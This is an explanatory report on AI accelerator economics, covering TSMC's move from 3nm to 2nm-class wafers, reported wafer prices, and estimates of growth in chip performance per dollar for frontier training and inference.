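# AI chip price-performance after 3nm and the cost of 2nm-class chips for frontier training

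## How an AI chip is made and paid for

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. It is sold as a single package containing several pieces of silicon, some for calculation and some for memory. The leading families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. TSMC processes discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts them into chips. It is now moving from a manufacturing generation it calls 3nm to an expensive new one it calls 2nm. TSMC publishes no prices, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be Among the First to Adopt TSMC A16* (2025) relayed industry talk of nearly $27,000 for a 2nm wafer and more than $30,000 for the variant Nvidia would use.

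Even if 2nm wafers cost up to 50% more than 3nm wafers, training the largest AI models won't necessarily become more expensive, and the growth of computing power won't necessarily slow. According to TSMC, a 2nm chip packs only about 15% more circuitry into a given area, so at the top of that price range the silicon for a given circuit would cost about 30% more (1.5 divided by 1.15). But silicon is only part of the cost of training a model, which also includes memory, assembly, profit margins, servers and buildings. A new chip also works faster than the one it replaces.

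### What a training run consumes

The amount of computation in AI work is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Current accelerators run at several petaFLOP/s, where one petaFLOP is 10^15 operations. To add up different models of chip, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 from 2022.

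A chip's speed means little without its numerical precision, the number of bits that represent each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But AMD gives its MI455X, the first 2nm accelerator, a peak of 5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits, so the first halving quadruples the speed and the second doubles it. Comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed can therefore mislead by a factor of eight. Lower precision has steadily added to apparent progress, but Epoch AI considers this source of gains nearly exhausted because common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

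A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips pass data through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), over and over for weeks or months. The size of a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. For example, at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 5 petaFLOP/s each perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

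Developers have increased every term of that product. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, GPT-3 (2020) used an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips and GPT-4 (2023) a reported 25,000 A100s. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. A new manufacturing generation directly affects only the last and smallest of these. It also affects how many chips a budget can buy, so price matters as much as speed.

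### From wafer to package

A chip is designed for one manufacturing process, and the design takes a year or more, so a firm commits to a process long before it has anything to sell. The factory then builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer 300 mm across. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals etch away what the pattern exposes, and the cycle repeats through hundreds of steps. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

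A saw then cuts the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies. AI chips use very large dies. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators each contain two dies of a little over 800 mm², and fewer than 100 such dies fit on a wafer, according to heise's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology*. Dies of this size are close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia says that Rubin, Blackwell's successor, also joins two dies at that limit.

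The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The customer pays for the whole wafer, so each defective die raises the cost of the working ones. A stray particle can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to be hit by one. Designers build in spares so that a die with a defect can still be used. Each compute die of the MI455X has 34 processor blocks but uses only 32, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. Designers also split the design into chiplets, smaller dies that work together in one package, so that a defect wastes less silicon.

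Chiplets also let a chipmaker use the more expensive 2nm wafers for only part of a product, because the dies in a package can be made on different processes. AMD makes the MI455X's eight compute dies on 2nm and keeps the four dies that handle cache, internal traffic and outside connections on 3nm.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies, in stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip. Its price depends on the memory market and only loosely on what TSMC charges for logic wafers.

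Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring, which sits on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Yield matters again at this stage, and failures cost more because a failed package can mean scrapping good dies and expensive memory.

### What changes between 3nm and 2nm

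The names of manufacturing generations, or process nodes, stopped matching any physical length years ago, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC A16*. If every length on a chip shrank from 3 to 2, density would be 2.25 times as high. TSMC claims that N2P, the 2nm version it thinks most customers may choose, is 1.2 times as dense as N3E, an established 3nm version, for logic circuits and 1.15 times as dense for a whole chip. Whole chips gain less partly because on-chip memory hardly shrinks any more. Its density rose 11% from N3E to N2, and only 6% in the step before that, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*.

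The main change in the 2nm generation is the design of the transistor, the tiny switch from which all logic is built. A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that turns the current on and off. In the FinFET design of the 3nm generation, the channel is an upright fin with the gate around three of its sides. In the 2nm generation, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all sides, hence the terms "nanosheet" and "gate-all-around". This extra contact gives the gate better control, so less current leaks and the switch can run at a lower voltage. TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* dates the start of volume production to the fourth quarter of 2025. For N2P, TSMC advertises 18% more speed at the same power, or 36% less power at the same speed. A designer can choose either gain or part of each, but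 not both in full.

A16, the next member of the family, keeps the nanosheets but delivers power from the back of the wafer. On an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share space on the front. Moving the power wires to the back frees the front for signals and shortens the current's path, so less voltage is lost. TSMC says A16 is 8–10% faster than N2P or uses 15–20% less power, with up to 10% higher density. This suits large, power-hungry AI chips, but heise notes that the extra cost and complexity make A16 less attractive for phones. "2nm-class" covers N2, N2P, A16 and rival processes of the same generation. TSMC's next full generation, A14, is due to enter production in 2028.

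These gains are modest compared with those claimed for new accelerators. The MI455X has four times the peak 8-bit speed of AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, with the same number of processor blocks. According to StorageReview, the whole increase comes from each block doing more per clock cycle. A better process helps provide the space and power for that, but most of such an increase comes from the chip's design.

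### Which chips use which node

Nvidia usually lets others go first on a new node. AMD was first to put an AI accelerator on 2nm, while several reports, including Notebookcheck's, place Rubin on N3P, a refined 3nm process. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin does not name the node. The plans for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, are less certain. *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese trade report from August, forecasts Feynman on A16 in the second half of 2028. In July, *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) described a prospective deal for Intel to supply some of the wafers and packaging.

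Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) describes Trainium3 as the firm's first 3nm AI chip. Its successor should enter service in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. Google introduced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026. The 8tx and 8i Max followed in November, but Hardwareluxx's *Google erweitert TPU-Portfolio* explains that they rearrange existing chip designs.

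**AI accelerators and their TSMC process nodes, as of early December 2026**

| Accelerator | Date | Node | Basis for the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | 2022 | 4nm-class | Reported only: TrendForce |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | 4nm-class | Reported only: TrendForce |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 3nm | Maker: Amazon |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | April 2026 | Unconfirmed | None |
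| AMD MI455X | Launch July 2026 | N2 with N3 | Maker: AMD; split between dies: StorageReview |
| Nvidia Rubin | In production 2026 | N3P | Reported only: Notebookcheck |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 | Unconfirmed | None |
| Nvidia Feynman | Second half of 2028 | A16 | Reported only: 快科技 |

If the reports are right, 2nm wafer prices will not directly affect the cost of Nvidia's accelerators before 2028, so for the next two years they will directly affect mainly Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia's accelerators made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

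### Who pays whom

Each company in the chain pays its suppliers. TSMC and the memory makers buy lithography machines from ASML. The chip designer pays TSMC for wafers and packaging, and also pays for the HBM. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build the designer's accelerators into complete machines for the data centre owner, who adds a building, cooling and electricity. The AI developer rents computing time or owns the data centre itself. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

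Nvidia pays some suppliers well in advance to reserve capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* mentions $1.1 billion for chip testing alone. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and much of this hardware therefore has no market price. But Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027, and Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, see an opportunity for it because rival chip sellers charge large markups.

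Four different figures along this chain all pass for "the cost of a chip":

- Component cost is what the parts and assembly of one accelerator cost its designer, before research spending and profit.
- Chip price is what the designer charges. The share of it left after production cost is the gross margin, which heise puts above 70% for Nvidia.
- System price covers the complete machine. AMD's Helios rack, for instance, holds 72 accelerators along with host processors, network switches and liquid cooling.
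- Cost per unit of computing divides what the buyer pays by the work the hardware does. For a training run the relevant payment is the amortised cost, the part of the purchase price that falls to the period of use when the owner spreads it over the hardware's working life.

A chip's price can rise while the cost of computation falls. Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much at release as its P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it delivers seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

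An example with invented round numbers shows how wafer prices affect system prices. Suppose an accelerator has a component cost of $10,000, including $1,000 of logic silicon, and the designer keeps a gross margin of 75%. The chip price is then $40,000, and adding $20,000 for its share of the server and network brings the system price to $60,000 per chip. If wafer prices rise by 50%, the component cost rises by $500. At the same 75% margin, the chip price rises to $42,000 and the system price to $62,000, an increase of about 3%. A chip 18% faster than the old one would still cut the cost per unit of computing by 12%. But if logic silicon were half of the original component cost, the same wafer increase would raise the system price to $70,000, and the 18% gain in speed would barely offset it.

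## Measuring performance per dollar and its past growth

Performance per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its price. Published estimates of its growth range from 32% to 49% a year. Over five years, the computing that a dollar buys grows fourfold at the lower rate and more than sevenfold at the higher rate. Much of the gap comes from analysts' initial choices about which speed, price, and chips to count.

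### Which speed

Peak speed comes from the maker's specification sheet and is the same for every buyer. Achieved speed depends on the model, the network between the chips and the software. In training it might range from 20% to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, a benchmark that times standard training jobs, AMD got about 20% more speed from unchanged chips through better software, and Nvidia got 20–85% more, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. A series built on achieved speed would therefore mix progress in chips with progress in software. Analysts usually compare chips on peak speed and apply utilisation, the share of peak achieved, when costing a particular run.

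Numerical precision is harder to settle. The simplest rule is to compare every chip at one precision, traditionally 32 bits, but this leaves out the circuits that do most AI work. Nvidia's H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, largely because it has tensor cores, units that specialise in multiplying matrices. The choice of precision can also reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, offered the most 32-bit performance per dollar, but at 4 bits Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much as the Radeon.

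Counting each chip at its lowest precision has the opposite fault, because every halving of the bits then looks like a doubling of progress. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a compromise:

TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its bit width gives the same TPP, about 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, so the narrower format doesn't raise the chip's TPP by itself. The correction is imperfect, because AMD's MI455X runs four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which doubles its TPP. And a developer who moves a training run on an H100 from 16 bits to 8 gets twice the operations for the same money, although the chip's TPP is unchanged. Pricing a specific run therefore requires the chip's speed at the precision the run will use.

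### Which price

Launch prices are the easiest to find, but they go out of date. In its 2026 series, Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The same chip therefore gave a 2025 buyer 15% more speed per dollar than a 2023 buyer, before adjusting for inflation. Transaction prices reflect such price cuts, but they vary with the customer and the size of the order, and analysts have to piece them together from press reports and executives' remarks. For chips with no sale price, the 2023 study worked back from cloud rental prices by assuming a 40% profit margin. The 2026 series instead uses procurement cost, which is what Google or Amazon pays the partners that manufacture its chips.

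An analyst can measure performance per dollar for the best chip on sale or as an average across all chip spending. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar in the 2026 series, but purchases at the end of 2025 averaged only 1.4 × 10^12. The average includes chips that few buyers would choose freely, such as the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. A forecaster needs the average to convert the industry's total spending into total computing power. For a single developer, the chips it can buy matter more.

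The price can also cover the chip alone or the whole system. Epoch AI's 2026 figures, which cover the accelerator alone, show Nvidia's GB300 offering 32% more TPP per dollar than the GB200, an earlier chip of the same Blackwell generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts the full hourly cost of owning and running the hardware, which it puts at $2.21 per GB200 and $2.65 per GB300. Its *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a 1.5-fold rise in peak 4-bit speed, which is a 25% gain per dollar at those costs.

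Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. The 2026 series grows by 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and by 45% in nominal dollars. Epoch AI adjusts using US consumer prices, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*. Our World in Data found no AI-specific price index and reasoned that consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought. A forecaster with a budget in nominal dollars should use the lower rate.

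### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The 2026 series covers 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and the Chinese firm Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The result is an average of the chips' individual values, weighted by spending. The table shows the calculation for the last quarter of 2025, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

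**Performance per dollar of AI chips sold in the fourth quarter of 2025**

| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | TPP per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending × TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| All others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
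| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives an average performance per dollar 2.3 times that of an H100. An H100 at $26,000 provides about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, so the average was 1.4 × 10^12, compared with 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023.

Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to all twelve quarters and gets growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. A calculation from the first and last quarters alone gives about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the average dipped during 2023, stayed low well into 2024 and then climbed steeply.

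Average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The GB200 and GB300 together accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Since each chip has a fixed peak speed and most have a fixed price, the average changes almost entirely because buyers switch chips. The switch to Blackwell was largely complete by the end of 2025, and the average rose by only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters.

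The weights are estimates. Epoch AI has a direct disclosure from Amazon for Trainium2 but relies on outside analysts for Huawei's volumes. The series also counts chips when they are sold, which can be well before they start running.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

The table's scores for the TPU v6e (5.88) and the GB300 (2.33) are not directly comparable because they are based on different kinds of prices. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, whereas Google pays production cost plus the margin of a manufacturing partner such as Broadcom, which is typically lower than Nvidia's. Amazon buys Trainium2 on similar terms to Google's.

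If Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 70%, about the level that heise gives for Nvidia, the chip's procurement cost would be 30% of its selling price, and its score would fall from 5.88 to 1.76, the same as the GB200's. At the same margin, Trainium2's score would fall from 4.38 to 1.31. Actual prices to outside customers may carry a lower margin. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to customers, so transaction prices may soon replace some of these assumptions.

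Procurement cost is the right figure for Google's own training runs, although it leaves out what Google spends on designing the chip. It is the wrong figure for a developer that rents TPUs through Google's cloud, because the rent includes Google's profit. Valuing chips at procurement cost also affects the trend. The v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending at the end of 2025 but 11% of the performance. If more spending moves to chips that Epoch AI values at procurement cost, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves.

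### Slower estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard now uses the 49% as its headline figure for chips. Epoch's other work points to slower growth. Its overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Its 2023 study found a doubling every 2.1 years for AI accelerators and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

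**Three estimates of growth in performance per dollar**

| Estimate | Speed | Price | Weighting | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2026, AI chips | Peak TPP | Transaction price or procurement cost | By spending | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Epoch AI 2023, AI accelerators | Peak at 32 bits | Launch price, or rental price less margin | Each chip counts once | 2010–2023 | 39% |
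| Epoch AI 2023, GPUs in general | Peak at 32 bits | Launch price | Each chip counts once | 2006–2021 | 32% |

The first difference is precision. A 32-bit series leaves out tensor cores, where designers have put much of their effort. Across the accelerators in the 2023 study, 16-bit tensor operations ran on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones, and on the H100 about 15 times as fast. TPP halves those ratios to allow for the narrower numbers, but the H100's 16-bit tensor figure is still more than seven times its 32-bit one. As long as low-precision speed grows faster than 32-bit speed, a TPP series will rise faster than a 32-bit one. Our World in Data's series also uses 32-bit speed, so it has the same bias, and it covers only GPUs.

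Weighting and dates also matter. The 2023 study counts each chip once, at its release date, regardless of how many units it sold. The 2026 series records a new chip only as buyers adopt it, which concentrates progress in the quarters when spending shifts to new chips. Those quarters fall in 2024 and 2025, after the older study ended. The H100's falling price also adds a little, because a series based on launch prices would not include it.

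Some of the gap may also be noise. The 90% interval around the 2.1-year doubling time runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years. That is equivalent to growth of 27% to 54% a year, which overlaps most of the interval around the newer figure.

### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison of two chips many years apart is a useful check on the fitted rates. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. In 2025 dollars the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 36.)

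The GB300 began selling in 2025, so the gap is about nine years. The annual rate is the ninth root of each ratio:

- performance: 200^(1/9) ≈ 1.80, or 80% a year
- price: 5.5^(1/9) ≈ 1.21, or 21% a year
- performance per dollar: 37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49, or 49% a year

The comparison also implies that the GB300 costs roughly $42,000, which is 5.5 times the P100's inflation-adjusted release price. The P100 cost $5,700 at release, or about $7,700 in 2025 dollars.

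The result matches the 49% from the 2023–2025 series partly by luck. The P100 had no tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with its next data centre chip, so the nine-year rate includes a large one-off gain. TPP also leaves out much of what buyers gained from moving to number formats with fewer bits. The rate also depends on the end points. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 0.63 in the quarterly data, and its GB200, released in 2024, scores 1.72. That is a 2.7-fold gain in four years, or close to 30% a year.

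### Fitting a trend across a change of generation

The A100 comparison spans two generation changes with very unequal gains. In early 2023 the H100 scored 0.80 against the A100's 0.63, a gain of 27%. The GB200 then scored 1.72, more than double the H100's early score. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also judged the H100's gain over the A100 poor once they counted the total cost of ownership, because Nvidia had raised the price so much.

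The 2023–2025 series covers nearly all of the shift to Blackwell but only the end of the shift to the H100 and H200, which already accounted for almost half of spending in the first quarter of the series. The slope of the fitted line therefore depends heavily on how much Blackwell improved performance per dollar and on how many flat quarters the series includes before and after that jump.

A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have shown growth of 6% a year, implying that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing five years later. A trend fitted only to the period from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 would have shown a doubling every year, implying a 32-fold gain over five years. The full series gives a 7.3-fold gain. All three projections use the same data, and the confidence interval only partly captures this uncertainty, because resampling twelve quarters cannot show whether Blackwell was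 a typical generation.

Comparing chips at the same point in each generation's life, such as release, and across several generations gives a safer measure of growth. On that basis, the slower estimates of roughly 30% to 40% a year describe the long run better than the 49% does, at least for buyers who pay market prices. The higher rate, however, reflects real purchases and the speeds that AI developers use. A forecast should therefore include both rates, though whether either trend can last is a separate question.

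### What peak speed misses when chips run models

All these series use peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well a chip handles inference (running a finished model for users). A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, so its arithmetic units are often idle.

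*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. According to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the test workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Memory capacity limits how many such requests fit on a chip, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory supplies data, limits how fast they proceed.

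On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. A GB300 costs about $42,000 and an H200 about $26,000, so the GB300 offers roughly five times as much inference capacity per dollar, compared with 2.3 times as much TPP per dollar. The total inference capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of that inference capacity but half of the peak speed.

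The index models what the hardware could do and ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput. But direct measurements also show much larger gains than peak speed implies. SemiAnalysis ran the model DeepSeek R1 on GB300s and H100s, with each user receiving 45 tokens per second. Each GB300 produced 8,703 tokens per second at $0.07 per million tokens, and each H100 produced 739 at $0.44, so the gain per dollar was sixfold. At 71 tokens per second per user, it was thirteenfold.

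Chips of the same generation can differ by more than their specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis calculated from peak speed that the GB300 could deliver at most 25% more performance per dollar than the GB200, but the gain it measured on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 131%. The GB300 has more memory, so a rack of them can divide the model among its chips in an efficient arrangement that doesn't fit on a rack of GB200s.

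Such gains do not carry over directly to training. A training run processes many tokens together and reuses each parameter it fetches, so arithmetic speed limits it more often, and TPP with a realistic utilisation remains the better starting point. The index is also even more sensitive to the choice of generation. Inference capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but Epoch AI expects it to rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Rubin generation's VR200.

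## Estimating the cost of a 2nm die from the wafer price

To estimate the performance per dollar of a chip that is not yet on sale, an analyst can start from the cost of its silicon, which depends on the price of a wafer, the number of dies that fit on it and the share of them that work. The number of dies can be calculated from the dimensions of the wafer and the die, but TSMC keeps the wafer price and the yield secret. When Reuters asked about reports of price rises for 2027, a spokesperson replied that TSMC does not comment on pricing, according to The Standard. The prices below therefore come from leaks, analysts and the trade press.

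### What a 2nm wafer costs

Most reports put a TSMC 2nm wafer at about $30,000. They disagree more about the price of a 3nm wafer, and therefore about the size of the increase from 3nm to 2nm. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites two conflicting accounts, from EE Times and Investor.com. Sims cites a third, from Taiwan's Commercial Times, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*. The highest figure, in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, also comes from the Taiwanese press.

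**Reported prices of TSMC wafers**

| Original report | 3nm wafer | 2nm-class or later wafer | Increase | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE Times | About $20,000 | $30,000 or more | 50% or more | TrendForce |
| Investor.com | $25,000–27,000 | About $30,000 | 10–20% | TrendForce |
| Commercial Times, all customers | About $18,000 (implied) | $30,000 | About 66% | Sims |
| Commercial Times, Apple | None given | Nearly $27,000 | None given | TrendForce |
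| Commercial Times, Nvidia with backside power | None given | Over $30,000 | None given | TrendForce |
| China Times, "more advanced nodes" | None given | Up to $45,000 | None given | Tom's Hardware |

The first two accounts may both be right, but for different dates. Tom's Hardware's list of rumoured prices gives $18,000–20,000 for a 3nm wafer in late 2022. *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (TechInsights, 2026) reports that TSMC raises its prices every year. A rise of 8% a year would have turned $20,000 in 2022 into about $25,000 in 2025. Nobody has reported that rate, but something close to it would reconcile the two accounts. The 50% would then be the difference between the two nodes' launch prices, and the 10–20% would be the difference between their prices in 2025. A designer choosing between 3nm and 2nm today needs the second comparison, while the first is better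 suited to long-run trends.

Customers also pay different prices. Apple is the largest buyer of TSMC's newest processes, and Tom's Hardware thinks it pays less than others, which would explain the $27,000 figure. A discount might also explain one of the low 3nm figures, since analyst Ben Bajarin's $18,000 estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, comes from a discussion of Apple's chips. If both figures describe Apple's prices, it pays about 50% more per wafer for 2nm than for 3nm. But TweakTown's *TSMC sets production price of 2nm node at $30,000 per wafer* relayed a report that TSMC gives no discounts on 2nm.

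Nvidia's wafers would cost more partly because A16, the variant with backside power, needs extra steps. After building the transistors as usual, TSMC bonds the wafer face down to a blank one, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometres and lays the power wiring on the exposed back.

The $45,000 figure is the least useful because the reports disagree about which process it describes. Tom's Hardware applied it to A16, while TechNode, citing the Commercial Times, applied it to the 1.4nm generation, which TSMC calls A14. In October 2026, The News' *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* also gave $45,000 for A14. That reading fits better with the other reports because it allows for an A16 price a little above $30,000. A forecast for Nvidia's Feynman could use $45,000 as a high case.

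TSMC's accounts provide a rough check on the wafer price. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $46.7 billion, of which 2nm contributed 8%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC calculates the 8% on wafer revenue alone, so 2nm sales were at most $3.7 billion. That would pay for about 41,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each, or 62,000 at $20,000. TSMC planned capacity of 60,000 a month for 2026, according to TweakTown. At $20,000, it would have had to sell the output of its whole planned capacity while production was still ramping up, so $30,000 is more plausible, unless TSMC has expanded faster than planned.

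Dividing TSMC's total revenue by its total wafers gives a much lower number, because most of the wafers come from older, cheaper processes. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* put shipments in the quarter at 4.476 million wafers, which works out to $10,400 of revenue per wafer. Changes in this average are just as misleading, because it rises whenever customers move to newer nodes, even if no individual price changes. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether TSMC's average wafer price might grow 20% for a second year, finance chief Wendell Huang said that each new node has its own pricing, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026).

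### The 2027 price rises

TSMC plans to raise its base prices by 5–10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and product, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by The Standard. Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that orders beyond a customer's original projections could cost a further 10–15%. A $30,000 wafer would then cost $31,500–33,000 within the forecast and up to about $37,500 beyond it. At the top of both ranges, a firm that orders 20% more wafers than it projected would pay an average of $33,750 per wafer. The premium matters most to companies whose demand exceeds their forecasts, as AI chip designers' demand often has.

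Later reports mention larger increases. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (November 2026) describes notices to Taiwanese chip designers of increases from 10% to more than 20%. But these cover several manufacturers and many kinds of chip, and TrendForce expects the sharpest increases on 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size that no AI accelerator uses. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from October, is more relevant because it reports that 2nm and 3nm customers could face TSMC's steepest increases. If both nodes' prices rise by the same percentage, silicon becomes more expensive but the choice between the nodes does not change.

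The wafer price also depends on where the factory is. AMD put the premium for chips from TSMC's Arizona plant at 5–20%, and some industry sources gave up to 30% for 4nm, according to TrendForce. A 5–20% premium would raise the price of a $30,000 wafer to $31,500–36,000. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed in October 2026 that prices will vary with the place of production and the technology, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* from 三立新聞網. Location will matter more for 2nm once TSMC starts production at the Arizona factories it announced in July for 2nm and later processes.

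### Why the price is unlikely to fall soon

TSMC's results suggest that the wafer price will not fall, even though new chips often get cheaper to make as a factory gains experience. On the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang predicted that starting 2nm production would lower the company's gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of the year. The margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter, with cost savings elsewhere offsetting part of the effect.

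These figures give a crude estimate of the margin on 2nm. If 2nm brought in 8% of revenue and lowered the average margin by 3 points, its margin was about 38 points below that of the rest of the business (3 divided by 0.08). If it lowered the average by 4 points, the gap was 50 points. The margin on 2nm would then be between 20% and 32%, and a $30,000 wafer would cost TSMC $20,000–24,000 to make. Much of that cost probably comes from new equipment that is not yet running at full capacity.

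TSMC's cost per wafer should fall as output grows, and the company expects to more than double its capacity for the 2nm family in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of the October call. But TSMC also expects 2nm to become structurally more profitable than 3nm, according to a summary of an earlier call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. To achieve that, it would have to keep much of the saving. Wei told analysts in July that he would not impose the sudden four- or fivefold price increases seen in memory chips, but he gave no hint of a price cut.

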